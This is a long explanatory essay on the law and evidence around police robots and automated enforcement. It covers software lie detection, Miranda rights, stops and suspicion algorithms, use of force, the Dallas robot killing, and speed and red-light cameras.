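### Can software tell when someone is lying?

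Questioning a suspect also involves deciding which answers to believe. Lie-detection software looks for patterns that differ between true and false statements. Depending on the system, it may measure eye movements or brief changes of expression, the pitch and pauses of the voice, or the amount of detail in a statement. Developers train the software on examples labelled true or false, and it then scores new statements. Unlike a detector for missing helmets, it cannot directly detect what it is looking for. A pause may come from lying, but also from fear, a stammer or the effort of speaking a foreign language.

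Thomasen describes a kiosk for border crossings, built by researchers based mainly at the University of Arizona, that was one of the first machines to combine questioning with lie detection. An animated figure on a screen asks travellers questions and may show them pictures of contraband, while cameras and a microphone record their reactions. The software then automatically determines whether they need further screening.

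The European Union funded a similar project called iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and included trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travellers answered an animated border guard's questions through a webcam, and software scored their small facial movements for signs of deception. The system was around 75% accurate in an early test on about 30 people, but that sample was far too small to justify using it on millions of travellers. When a reporter from The Intercept tried the system in 2019 and answered honestly, it marked four of her sixteen answers as false.

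People are also poor at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which tests language models as lie detectors, puts human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. It also warns that the signs of lying vary between individuals and cultures, so software that works on one group may fail on another.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of software that judges words alone, gives a better figure. It combined the results of 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% where half of the statements were lies. Newer technology had barely improved accuracy. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them without special training. Structured methods in which trained people analyse a statement reach about 70%,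 so the software roughly matches the best human methods and clearly beats unaided judgement. Loconte and colleagues therefore consider it the best option available, and it can handle far more statements than people can.

But the figure comes mostly from material unlike a police interview. Two-fifths of the studies used fake reviews, and only about one in eight used statements that researchers could fully verify as true or false. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset, and some models have dropped to chance when tested on a different kind of lie.

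Even impressive results on real suspects may be misleading. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI did little better than chance on hotel reviews but reached nearly 80% on statements from real trials. Nobody can be sure who lied in a trial, and Loconte and colleagues explain that such datasets may infer it from the court's decision. A model can then score well by agreeing with the court, even when the court convicted an innocent person.

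Suppose a robot did reach 74.4% accuracy on the street, for both lies and true statements, and 100 of the 1,000 people it questioned were lying. It would catch 74 of the liars and accuse 230 honest people, so about three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong. An accusation would still roughly triple the odds that the person was lying, which might justify another question but is weak evidence for anything more.

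A robot's lie detector could also bring back the presumption of guilt that a fixed script was meant to remove. Thomasen expects robots to use their readings to steer a conversation, choosing flattery, shame or intimidation according to how the person reacts. A truthful but frightened woman would then get harder questions because the software had misread her fear, and those questions would probably frighten her more. In Kassin's account, false confessions begin when an investigator wrongly believes that an innocent person is lying. A lie detector could make the same mistake, and officers might trust its result more because it comes with a number.

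### Silence, warnings and confessions

American law protects people under police questioning in three main ways. The Fifth Amendment lets them refuse to incriminate themselves. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires the police to tell suspects in custody, before interrogating them, that they may stay silent, that their words can be used against them, and that they may have a lawyer. Courts also exclude involuntary confessions.

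The Miranda warning is required only for questioning in custody, which means an arrest or something close to it. In *Berkemer v. McCarty* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary traffic stop doesn't normally count. A patrol robot could therefore ask the woman about the honey during a brief stop without giving her the warning. A shopping centre's own security robot would generally be exempt too, unless it was working for the police. Police also don't need to give a warning when suspects don't know they are talking to the police, as the court ruled about an undercover agent in *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990). That ruling may become more important because at least one company now offers police departments AI characters for use online, according to KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026).

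When a Miranda warning is necessary, a machine might give it better than an officer does. Officers can rush through the words, and a suspect may nod without understanding them. Ferguson and Leo (2017) proposed a "Miranda app" that would explain the rights and how to use them or give them up, then test whether the suspect had understood. The test is valuable because a confused suspect who says "yes" is hard to tell from one who has made a decision.

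The robot would also have to recognise when someone uses those rights. The Supreme Court requires a clear request for a lawyer, and human judges have applied that rule harshly. In 2017 a justice on Louisiana's supreme court treated a suspect's request for a "lawyer dog" as ambiguous, although the man was evidently using "dog" as a form of address. Speech software could also miss a request because of an accent or background noise. But a designer could have the robot stop questioning whenever it hears the word "lawyer", which would protect suspects more than the law requires.

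Sensors create a harder problem for the right to silence. If a robot shows a suspect a photograph of a knife and measures her eyes, the measurements may be treated as evidence that she recognised the knife, even though she said nothing. The Supreme Court decided in *Schmerber v. California* (1966) that the Fifth Amendment protects testimony but not physical evidence such as blood. It added that lie-detector tests might count as testimony, since they seek a response to questions. Thomasen thinks that robot interrogation puts both privacy and the right to silence at serious risk, and wants limits on what the machines may collect. Her 2012 draft said that the technology offered "improved methods" of getting at the truth, but *Examining the Constitutionality of Robot Enhanced Interrogation* (Thomasen, 2016) calls them "purportedly improved".

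People may also be less likely to stay silent when a machine questions them. Thomasen cites Joseph Weizenbaum, who found in the 1960s that users of ELIZA, his very simple conversation program, quickly told it personal things. Later researchers suggested that artificial characters seem less threatening than people. None of this shows that a suspect would admit a crime to a police robot, and someone who knows that officers will read every word may say less. If people do talk more freely to a robot, that is helpful with a frightened witness, but it is fair to a suspect only if she understands who is listening.

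A judge deciding whether a confession was voluntary looks at all the circumstances, including the suspect's age or vulnerability and how the police questioned her. *Statement Suppression Motions* explains that courts ask whether the questioning overbore the suspect's will, but have come to give as much weight to police mistreatment itself. A robot that never shouts or threatens would avoid some of the most obvious abuses, and its recording would help the judge check how the suspect was questioned.

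A robot's patience could cause trouble. Human interrogators get hungry and want to go home, which roughly limits how long they question someone. A robot could ask the same polite question for fourteen hours, so it would need a time limit that nobody at the station could switch off. It would also need a rule about lying. American police may generally deceive suspects about the evidence, within limits, but a suspect can at least suspect that an officer who claims to have a video is bluffing. If a robot with six cameras tells a woman that it recorded her stealing a jar of honey, she has much less reason to doubt it, and she may start to wonder whether she really paid.

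## May a robot stop, hold or use force on a person?

If a patrol robot goes beyond questioning the woman at the market and blocks her way to keep her there, the police need a legal ground for holding her. If it grips her arm, a court may also have to decide whether that much force was reasonable. American judges developed these rules for human officers, who can explain a decision afterwards and might get hurt while making it.

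### When a robot is in the way

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and even a brief stop in the street is a seizure of the person. Under *Terry v. Ohio*, an officer seizes someone by restraining their liberty through physical force or a show of authority. For a show of authority, judges usually consider whether a reasonable person would have felt free to leave, but there is no seizure unless the person submits. In *California v. Hodari D.* (1991), a teenager kept running from an officer, so the seizure began only when the officer tackled him. Physical force used to restrain someone is a seizure even if the person doesn't submit. In *Torres v. Madrid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officers who shot a woman to restrain her had seized her, although she drove away.

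Police can also seize someone with an object. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police put an 18-wheel lorry across a road to stop a stolen car, and the driver died when he hit it. The Supreme Court treated the roadblock as a seizure because the police had meant it to stop him. A patrol robot that parks in front of the woman would stop her in much the same way. An accident is not a seizure, so the Knightscope robot that ran over a toddler's foot would not have seized him even if it had belonged to the police.

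The law is less clear if the robot only tells a person to stay where they are. Courts have decades of cases about officers' uniforms, drawn guns and tones of voice. But few people know whether a 100-kilogram machine can follow them, call an officer or fire a net, and a judge would have to decide how a reasonable person would understand its order.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and people acting for it. A shop's own robot comes under state law, which commonly lets a shopkeeper hold a suspected thief for a reasonable time.

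### What the officer must be able to explain

The detective in *Terry*, Martin McFadden, had patrolled the same part of Cleveland for 30 years. He suspected a robbery because the men walked past the shop window about a dozen times between them. He asked their names, and when they mumbled a reply, he patted down John Terry's coat and felt a pistol.

The Supreme Court upheld the search because McFadden could explain why the men's behaviour suggested a robbery. A stop must also stay within its purpose. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the court ruled that police could not prolong a completed traffic stop to walk a drug dog round the car unless they had reasonable suspicion of another crime.

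The pat-down, or frisk, has its own condition. The officer must reasonably believe that the person is armed and dangerous, because the purpose is to protect the officer and others nearby. Isaacs and colleagues use the frisk to show why lawmakers shouldn't simply apply the existing police rules to machines. Rules that limit the police, such as the need for suspicion before a stop, prevent harms that are just as bad when a robot does the stopping. Rules that give officers extra powers often exist because their work is dangerous, and a robot's remote operator is in no danger. So a robot should need reasonable suspicion to stop the woman, but it shouldn't automatically gain the power to search her coat. (If officers then came to finish the stop in person, they would be at risk, and the usual reason for a frisk would return.)

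Isaacs and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first whether robots should make stops at all. People are more likely to accept police authority if they trust whoever is using it, and a robot's appearance or way of speaking could damage that trust. Lawmakers might therefore forbid robot stops or allow them only under an officer's supervision.

### Can an alert supply the suspicion?

Before stopping someone, an officer establishes what happened, then infers whether those facts point to a crime. A robot that reports a person putting a jar in a pocket helps with the first step. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the law professor Michael Rich (2016), is about software that takes the second step, which only people used to do. According to Elon University's *Elon Law scholar on machines as crime fighters*, developers train such software on records of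 past criminals and non-criminals, and it learns which facts about a person make a crime likely, even though each fact may be innocent by itself.

If the software's output isn't enough to justify a stop, Rich would have judges weigh it as part of the totality of the circumstances, meaning everything the officer knew at the time. He compares it with information courts already handle, such as anonymous tips. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller said a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. The Supreme Court held that the tip did not justify a frisk, because the police had no sign that the caller knew about any crime.

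This approach lets the officer use information the software never had. Suppose the software flags the woman because she moves like past shoplifters, but the officer finds her chatting with the stallholder, who is her sister. The suspicion should then disappear. But the approach can also make weak evidence look stronger. If the software flagged her for seeming nervous, and the officer then cites her nervousness as confirmation, the officer has counted the same fact twice.

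Passing a robot's alert to an officer adds nothing to the evidence behind it. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the stop of a man based on another police department's wanted flyer, but only because that department had reasonable suspicion. A judge reviewing a stop based on a robot's alert would similarly need to know what the robot had detected.

Databases make this harder. *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (Blackman, 2014) presents an article that describes reasonable suspicion as a doctrine built on "small data", the few facts an officer can observe about a stranger. McFadden did not know the men he was watching. A robot with face recognition might identify them and find their criminal records while they were still on the street, which could make an ordinary walk past a shop look like preparation for a crime.

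The Supreme Court has accepted a stop based mostly on a database record. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a sheriff's deputy checked a pickup truck's number plate, learned that the owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The court held that he could reasonably infer that the owner was driving. It added that the suspicion might no longer be reasonable if, say, the owner was in his sixties and the driver was a woman in her twenties. Anyone can follow the deputy's inference and see what would defeat it, which isn't true of a score given without reasons.

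Brennan-Marquez (2017) argues in *Plausible Cause* that this difference matters most. He sees probable cause as a way of making the police account for their decisions, not as a matter of statistics. They must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and a judge must be able to examine the explanation. If the software flagged the woman because she wore a headscarf and came by bus, a judge who knew this could reject them as grounds for suspicion, however well they predicted theft. He also argues that judging depends more on prudence than on intelligence, so a cleverer machine would not answer his objection.

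*Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* considers whether a computer prediction with 80% accuracy would give police probable cause to search a car. It notes that when people made the predictions, courts consistently rejected statistical likelihood as too general. Police make lawful arrests on probabilities below 80%, so the objection must be that the figure describes cars of a certain kind and gives little information about the particular car police want to search.

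*A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* replies that Brennan-Marquez has a point about probable cause but relies on an imaginary device that hides flaws in his reasoning about machines. Real software can often show which act it detected and when. Human explanations aren't always reliable either, since an officer can act on a hunch and find the reasons later. *Florida v. Harris* is also a problem for Brennan-Marquez's argument because the court accepted an alert from a dog that couldn't explain it, though a judge understands why the smell of drugs suggests that drugs are nearby.

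Rich and Brennan-Marquez would probably agree about many alerts. If the robot reports that the woman pocketed a jar and walked past the cash box, an officer can repeat those facts to a judge. The two scholars differ most over an accurate score given without reasons. Brennan-Marquez has the stronger case here, because without the reasons neither the officer nor the judge can tell whether something the software missed would clear her.

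Judges also have less reason to trust an officer who relies on such a score. American courts often defer to officers because of their training and experience. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (Joh, 2019) argues that automation would undermine this deference. McFadden had 30 years of experience watching shoppers, but an officer who only follows alerts may never develop that skill.

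### Whose suspicion counts in England

Police in England and Wales, by contrast, have no general power to hold someone just to ask questions. In *Kenlin v Gardiner* (1967), the court ruled that an officer committed an assault when he took hold of a boy's arm to question him. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer who reasonably suspects that someone is carrying stolen goods may detain them for a search. The officer could therefore stop the woman to look for the honey, but would have to tell her the grounds first.

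An arrest requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the officer must reasonably believe that it is necessary, for example to allow a prompt investigation. The officer must hold the suspicion personally. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), a Northern Irish case that English courts follow, the House of Lords said that an officer may rely on what colleagues say at a briefing, but that a superior's order isn't enough by itself.

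The same reasoning should apply to a robot's alert. If the alert includes the evidence, an officer can consider it and form a suspicion. An officer who arrests the woman only because a screen displays "arrest" has no more grounds than one who follows an unexplained order. A robot acting alone would also lack the necessary power, which the Act gives to constables. American courts generally focus less on what an officer believed than on whether the known facts justified the stop, so a machine would fit their test a little more easily.

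### How much force is reasonable?

*Graham v. Connor* (1989), the leading American case on police force, began with the stop of an innocent man. Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a convenience store for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out. Connor, a police officer, found this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his explanation and shoved him into a police car. Graham had a broken foot and other injuries by the time Connor learned that nothing had happened at the store.

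The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the officers had used too much force, but it required lower courts to judge whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. These factors would give a robot little reason to grip a calm woman over a jar of honey.

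*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) arose after a Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence while fleeing a burglary. The court held that police may not use deadly force to prevent an escape unless they have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They should also give a warning if they can.

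In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must consider the events leading up to a police shooting, not just the moment the officer fires. If a robot cornered a frightened man and he then swung at it, a court could take the cornering into account.

Courts allow for mistakes because officers make quick decisions under stress. *Policing Police Robots* raises the possibility that robots should have less room for error, since they don't feel fear or anger. This seems right when a remote operator can safely wait, but it is less clear when a suspect is attacking someone else, because there may be no time.

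### What a robot would have to perceive and predict

In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro examines what a robot would need to use force lawfully. The paper is a draft related to his journal article *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016). He starts from the United Nations principles of 1990, which he reads as stricter than American law. Under these principles, police may use force only when it is necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury. They must direct it only at the person posing the threat, keep it proportionate, and answer for it publicly. Asaro thinks it would be irresponsible to build a robot to the American standards, partly because some of them permit force just to make people obey. But a robot would have to recognise a threat under either set of rules.

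People disagree about what a threat looks like. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King in 1991, defence experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight, though he may have been reacting to the blows. A robot's designers would have to decide whether it should interpret movements as those experts did or as ordinary viewers would. Asaro leans towards ordinary viewers, because people can't avoid making threatening gestures if only the police know which gestures count as threatening.

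Recognising a weapon is also difficult. Toy guns have orange tips, but an owner can remove them. A crutch is usually a medical aid, but a man could swing it at someone's head. The robot would have to work out how an object could cause harm and whether the person holding it intends that. Spoken threats can be just as misleading, since the person shouting may have no means of carrying them out.

The robot must then predict what will happen next. Asaro expects software to become good at predicting simple physical events, such as where a falling object will land. He is much more doubtful about people, partly because the robot's own behaviour affects theirs. If it predicts that a man will resist and moves in to restrain him, its approach may cause him to resist. Statistics about similar people can't show what this man would have done if the robot had kept its distance.

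A robot that correctly predicts an attack must still decide how much force to use. Shooting someone for threatening a punch would normally be disproportionate, so the robot would have to compare how serious the likely injuries are as well as estimate their chances. It would also have more options than a human officer. Asaro suggests it could grab the weapon or take the blow itself. His suggestion that it could aim a gun at a hand or foot is less convincing, because a limb is easy to miss and a bullet in the leg can still kill.

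A robot must stop using force when a suspect surrenders, for example by raising his hands, even if the surrender might be a trick. It must also recognise people who can't respond as expected. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot after he failed to follow spoken orders. A seizure or a panic attack could also look like defiance.

Some of Asaro's technical doubts are now dated. Software recognizes speech and gestures much better than it did in 2016, and a robot could display its orders in writing as well as speak them. But the harder part of the *Graham* test is deciding what a movement means when people who see it clearly still disagree, and better perception would not settle that.

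A robot can sometimes reduce the need for force without making any of these decisions. Isaacs and colleagues describe a call in Chula Vista about a man waving a gun. A police drone operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The drone gave the operator a better view and more time to interpret it.

### A machine has no life to defend

An officer may use force in self-defence because the law protects the officer's life. Asaro argues that a robot has no right to self-defence. It is an object, so an attacker can damage it but can't kill or injure it. Someone who fires at a robot in an empty car park threatens only property. If people are standing behind the robot, police may use force because those people are in danger.

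*Policing Police Robots* suggests that a robot might be allowed to use limited, non-lethal force to avoid destruction, with a human authorising it, if the law gave robots some protection. The law protects animals from cruelty, and lawmakers may one day extend some protection to robots, perhaps because abusing a lifelike machine encourages violence. But a law against damaging robots wouldn't require the robot to use force, because the police could record the damage and charge the person later.

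People can also claim self-defence against a robot. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes each case by the source of the threat, the person who responds and whoever that person protects, and concentrates on people who protect themselves from a ground robot. American law generally requires that the person reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent, and that they respond proportionately. Because the robot is property, a frightened person may be justified in destroying it even if the threat was fairly minor.

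In one of their examples, a tired person is walking home at night. A robot follows quietly at a constant distance, then speeds up to overtake. Route-planning software typically compares many paths and picks a short one that avoids collisions. This robot's path meets both criteria, but the person hears something following and then rushing closer. A planner that took self-defence into account would also have to factor in how the path seems to someone who doesn't know what the robot is doing.

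People can often signal peaceful intentions to each other. In *Rowe v. United States* (1896), a man kicked another man and then stepped back, and the Supreme Court held that he could regain his right to self-defence by withdrawing. Robots have no way of backing down that is as well understood. Copying human manners may not work. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted robots more when they approached quickly, but trusted humans more when they approached slowly. They recommend research into which robot movements people interpret consistently, and want companies to say publicly that a person's safety always matters more than the robot's.

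The paper offers design advice rather than a finished navigation system, mainly for ordinary robots such as delivery machines. A police robot, however, might frighten someone on purpose to keep them in place. People generally have no right to fight off a lawful arrest, but someone grabbed from behind by an unmarked machine may not know they are being arrested. The robot should therefore identify itself and say what it is doing before it comes close.

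### Do people obey robots?

A robot that can't use force depends on people obeying it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) reviews experiments on this, and their results are mixed. In one, people were more likely to obey a robot security guard if they thought it was humanlike, but several others found that a humanlike appearance made no significant difference. People doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot was in charge than when a human was. In another experiment, people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. One study found that a robot with authority had more influence, but another found that people complied more with a robot that had no authority.

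These tasks had low stakes, and no participant was trying to avoid arrest. A thief has more reason than a student doing a dull task to ignore a robot, although he may obey if he expects officers to arrive soon.

McClurg and Wagner tested whether robots could slow down someone who did not intend to obey them. They had men play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, where two students committed a mass shooting in 1999. Each participant wore a headset and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in the way. "Aggressive" robots raced to where software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds, and "passive" robots followed five metres behind him. Some robots did nothing more, some also used a siren and flashing lights, and some used smoke as well as the siren and lights.

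After 22 people dropped out or had equipment problems, 150 remained, with 30 in each group. They were university students and staff with an average age of 23.5.

| Robots' behaviour | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, presence only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

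The aggressive robots with smoke reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robots. Smoke seems to have caused most of the reduction. Adding it to the siren and lights cut the number of victims by about 36%, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding the siren and lights to an aggressive robot made no significant difference, nor did making robots with smoke aggressive rather than passive. All the robot groups combined averaged 26.2 victims, and the difference from having no robots narrowly missed significance after the correction.

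The comparison with the no-robot group needs some caution because the paper describes that group both as part of the experiment and as coming from an earlier study. If it came from the earlier study, differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of the gap. The comparison between robots with and without smoke doesn't have this problem.

The simulated robots also had perfect sensors and always had the shooter's location. A real shooter might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it, and smoke could make it harder for students to escape. McClurg and Wagner say more research is needed before any school relies on such a robot. Their result suggests that a machine could protect people by getting in an attacker's way, without shooting him. It offers little guidance on stopping a suspected shoplifter, because a man firing at students is clearly a threat.

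### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016, police in Dallas became the first in America to deliberately kill someone with a robot. The man, Micah Johnson, had shot dead five police officers and wounded several more. After negotiations failed, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it towards him and detonated the charge. The police chief, David Brown, said they "saw no other option".

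A commentator for the Future of Life Institute said the decision was legally comparable to a sniper pulling a trigger, because a person controlled the robot throughout. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, agreed that the choice of weapon generally doesn't change the constitutional test. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers.

Ryan Calo, whose definition of a robot many legal writers use, was shocked by the killing but thought the debate focused too much on the technology. In *Focus on Human Decisions, Not Technological Ethics of Police Robots*, he argues that the important question was whether police should have killed Johnson or incapacitated him, since a robot could have done either. Two months after the killing, Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect. This supports Calo's point that police can do more with a robot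 than send a bomb, though it doesn't prove that the Dallas police could have captured Johnson, who was still a danger to them.

Much also depends on how people interpret a robot's pictures, as Calo's example from Orlando shows. During the Pulse nightclub attack in 2016, a photograph led officials to think the gunman had strapped explosives to victims. It actually showed a battery part that had fallen from an exit sign or smoke detector.

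Distance could also make officers too ready to use force. In *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*, Joh accepts that an armed robot may make sense in a violent standoff but worries more about putting one in every patrol car. Isaacs and colleagues warn that an operator may come to see a suspect as a figure on a screen, and they quote a military drone pilot who compared his work to a video game. But an operator who isn't in danger can also wait and consult others, and Isaacs and colleagues say the effect of distance needs more study.

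On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and other options were inadequate. The police said they had no plans to give robots guns, but wanted to be able to attach explosives in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, the board banned such use for the time being and sent the proposal back to a committee. Police in Oakland had dropped a similar request that October.

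### Limits and rules

Besides Joh's ban on robots that decide for themselves to use a weapon, *Policing Police Robots* proposes national rules, because the United States has thousands of separate police departments. The federal government can't simply order local police to follow a policy, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them for equipment. A department might have to adopt rules on deadly force before it could buy a robot with federal money, though it could avoid those rules by using its own money.

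Isaacs and colleagues would rule out autonomous weapons and see a strong case against arming police robots at all. The Policing Project wants a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by robots, because police oversight is weak and researchers know too little about the effects. If a legislature allowed armed robots anyway, Isaacs and colleagues would hold their use to stricter standards than those for officers. Lawmakers might permit robotic force only where it replaced something deadlier. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and each use would be followed by an independent public review.

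They also want elected lawmakers to approve each type of robot for particular purposes, so police would need new approval for a machine with new abilities. This would be especially useful for patrol robots, since a software update could turn one that reads number plates into one that looks for thieves.

American laws cover police drones better than ground robots. A 2023 survey by Isaacs and colleagues found that 20 states had laws on police drones, nearly all of which required a warrant in some circumstances. Seven states had laws dealing with weapons on drones, and federal aviation law restricted such weapons nationwide. In 2015, North Dakota had allowed police drones to carry less-lethal weapons. For ground robots, the survey found bills in New York, California and Rhode Island but very little law in force.

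California's AB 481 is one of the more useful existing rules. Since 2022, the state law has required police to get approval from their local governing body for a policy on military equipment, which includes remotely controlled ground vehicles, and to report each year on how they use the equipment. It led to the vote in San Francisco. The law gives residents a chance to object, but it leaves the decision to each city or county and doesn't itself forbid armed robots.

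A person wrongly held or injured by a robot might still struggle to get compensation. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, American officials generally don't have to pay damages unless they violated a clearly established right, and courts often require an earlier case with very similar facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who was sitting with his hands up when police released a dog on him. An earlier ruling had protected a suspect who was lying down, but the court found the two situations too different. Almost any injury by a police robot would be new to the courts, so Isaacs and colleagues suggest a compensation scheme that doesn't depend on winning a lawsuit.

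## What are the arguments for letting machines judge guilt?

Supporters of machine judges think a machine could apply the law with less violence and less prejudice than human police. Some traffic stops end in a death, and some officers choose whom to stop by race. Most of the evidence comes from traffic enforcement, because speed cameras have been catching drivers for decades. In some places, no person looks at the case unless the driver objects.

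### Fewer encounters

*Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) proposes using robots and other technology to reduce face-to-face encounters, so that officers have fewer chances to shoot or insult drivers. It begins with the case of Dexter Reed, a 26-year-old whom Chicago police pulled over in March 2024. A lawyer said the stop was for not wearing a seat belt. Reed shot an officer in the forearm, and the police fired as many as 96 bullets in 46 seconds, killing him.

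A camera could have caught the seat belt violation. Several Australian states already use cameras to find unbelted drivers, and staff check the pictures before issuing a fine. No officer has to walk up to the car, which protects both the officer and the driver. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) makes the same argument with evidence from other countries, and adds that only ethical use will prevent new kinds of abuse.

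Hamilton and Shackelford also cite research that they interpret as showing that a police encounter is over three times as likely to end in death for a Black person. The study measured deaths per head of population, not per encounter, so the gap may arise partly because police stop Black people more often. If so, that would strengthen their argument, because eliminating unnecessary stops would prevent some of the deaths.

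But several of the killings they describe didn't begin with an offence that a machine could have judged. Sonya Massey had called the police about a suspected prowler near her home. Roger Fortson, an airman, was alone in his flat when deputies answering a disturbance call knocked at the wrong door. Ta'Kiya Young's case is closer to the jar of honey, because officers approached her car on suspicion of shoplifting. A machine could have recorded the theft and her number plate, and the police could have posted her a summons. The woman at the market has no number plate, so somebody would still have to stop her or identify her face.

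Machines can also cause encounters, as London's facial recognition cameras did when their alerts led to 962 arrests in a year. A city can also reduce stops without buying machines. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a numerical limit on the searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. In 2022 Philadelphia told its officers to stop pulling drivers over for several minor violations. That works for a broken tail light, but a city that stopped enforcing speed limits would put pedestrians at risk. The argument for machines is strongest for violations like speeding, because a camera can keep enforcing the law without officers present.

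### Why speeding suits a machine

Some motorway and tunnel systems already judge speeding cases from detection to fine. In one described on a University of Oxford law blog (2023), cameras read each car's number plate at a tunnel's entrance and exit. The system calculates the car's average speed and automatically issues a fine if that speed is above the limit.

If the tunnel is two kilometres long and the limit is 80 kilometres an hour, a car driving at exactly the limit takes 90 seconds to get through. A car that takes 72 seconds has averaged 100 kilometres an hour, so it must have reached at least that speed at some point, however slowly it passed the cameras. The proof consists of a distance and the two times recorded by the cameras, all of which a court can check.

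Speeding is also easier for a machine to judge because it is a strict liability offence. The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that such offences require a voluntary act but no proof of a mental element. The usual penalty is a modest fine, so a mistake does little harm, and the driver can appeal before paying and without having been detained.

Appeals are necessary even when the sensor works perfectly. The ACLU describes a driver who was waiting at a red light when an emergency vehicle came up behind him. He pulled forward into the junction to let it pass, a camera flashed, and a ticket arrived a week later. The camera correctly recorded him crossing the line, but any officer there would have known he did it to make way.

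Taking the honey has none of these advantages, except perhaps a small penalty. A camera can't measure ownership or intention, and the woman may lose her freedom before she can explain.

Even a small fine is a burden for some people. In *Automated Stategraft*, Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024) describe how Rodney Perry received eleven camera tickets within a year while starting a business in Chicago. They argue that American cities use cameras to cover budget shortfalls, at the expense of Black communities in particular.

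### Do the cameras work?

Speed cameras probably prevent injuries. *Speed Cameras for the Prevention of Road Traffic Injuries and Deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 28 studies that measured crashes, and all 28 found fewer crashes after the cameras were installed. Near the cameras, crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11% to 44%. The true effect may be smaller, because authorities tend to put cameras where there have recently been unusually many crashes, and in some of those places the number would have fallen anyway.

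Red-light cameras have a weaker record. *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) compared crashes in Houston before and after voters had the cameras switched off. The cameras had changed the kinds of crash but hadn't reduced the total number of crashes or injuries. Drivers who brake hard to avoid a ticket can be hit from behind. Even a machine that identifies every offence correctly may therefore not improve safety.

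Tickets change how people drive. In one Czech town, the system issues a fine only if a car is more than 14 kilometres an hour over the limit. Drivers just above that cut-off are much like those just below it, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of the fine. Among drivers who were fined, the share of later trips above the limit fell by a third, from about 30% to 20%.

It is harder to tell whether cameras treat people equally, and the best evidence comes from Chicago. The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*, first published by the American newsroom ProPublica, covers a network of cameras at nearly 300 locations. Households in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic postcodes received tickets at about twice the rate of those in mostly white ones. Speed cameras don't take race into account, but people decide where to put them, and wide, fast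 roads through poor neighbourhoods encourage speeding.

A fairer test compares the race of ticketed drivers with that of everyone who drives past the cameras. *The Racial Composition of Road Users, Traffic Citations, and Police Stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data to estimate who was on each Chicago street. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of police stops. The camera tickets therefore matched the mix of drivers much more closely than the police stops did. The estimate depends on guessing drivers' race from where their phones are at night, and officers stop cars for many things besides speeding, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to these factors alone.

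Both findings can be true. Each camera may treat the drivers who pass it almost identically while the network as a whole fines Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Slow Boring, an American politics newsletter, accepts the disparity but defends the cameras. It argues that the priority should be pedestrians killed by reckless drivers, and that cameras are a much better way to slow traffic than flooding an area with police. That is a good reason to keep the cameras, but it doesn't justify any particular fine. Chicago's recent expansion came mainly from lowering the threshold for a fine in 2021, from ten miles an hour over the limit to six, rather than from adding cameras. Elected officials had changed which drivers to fine, and that decision had nothing to do with the software's accuracy.

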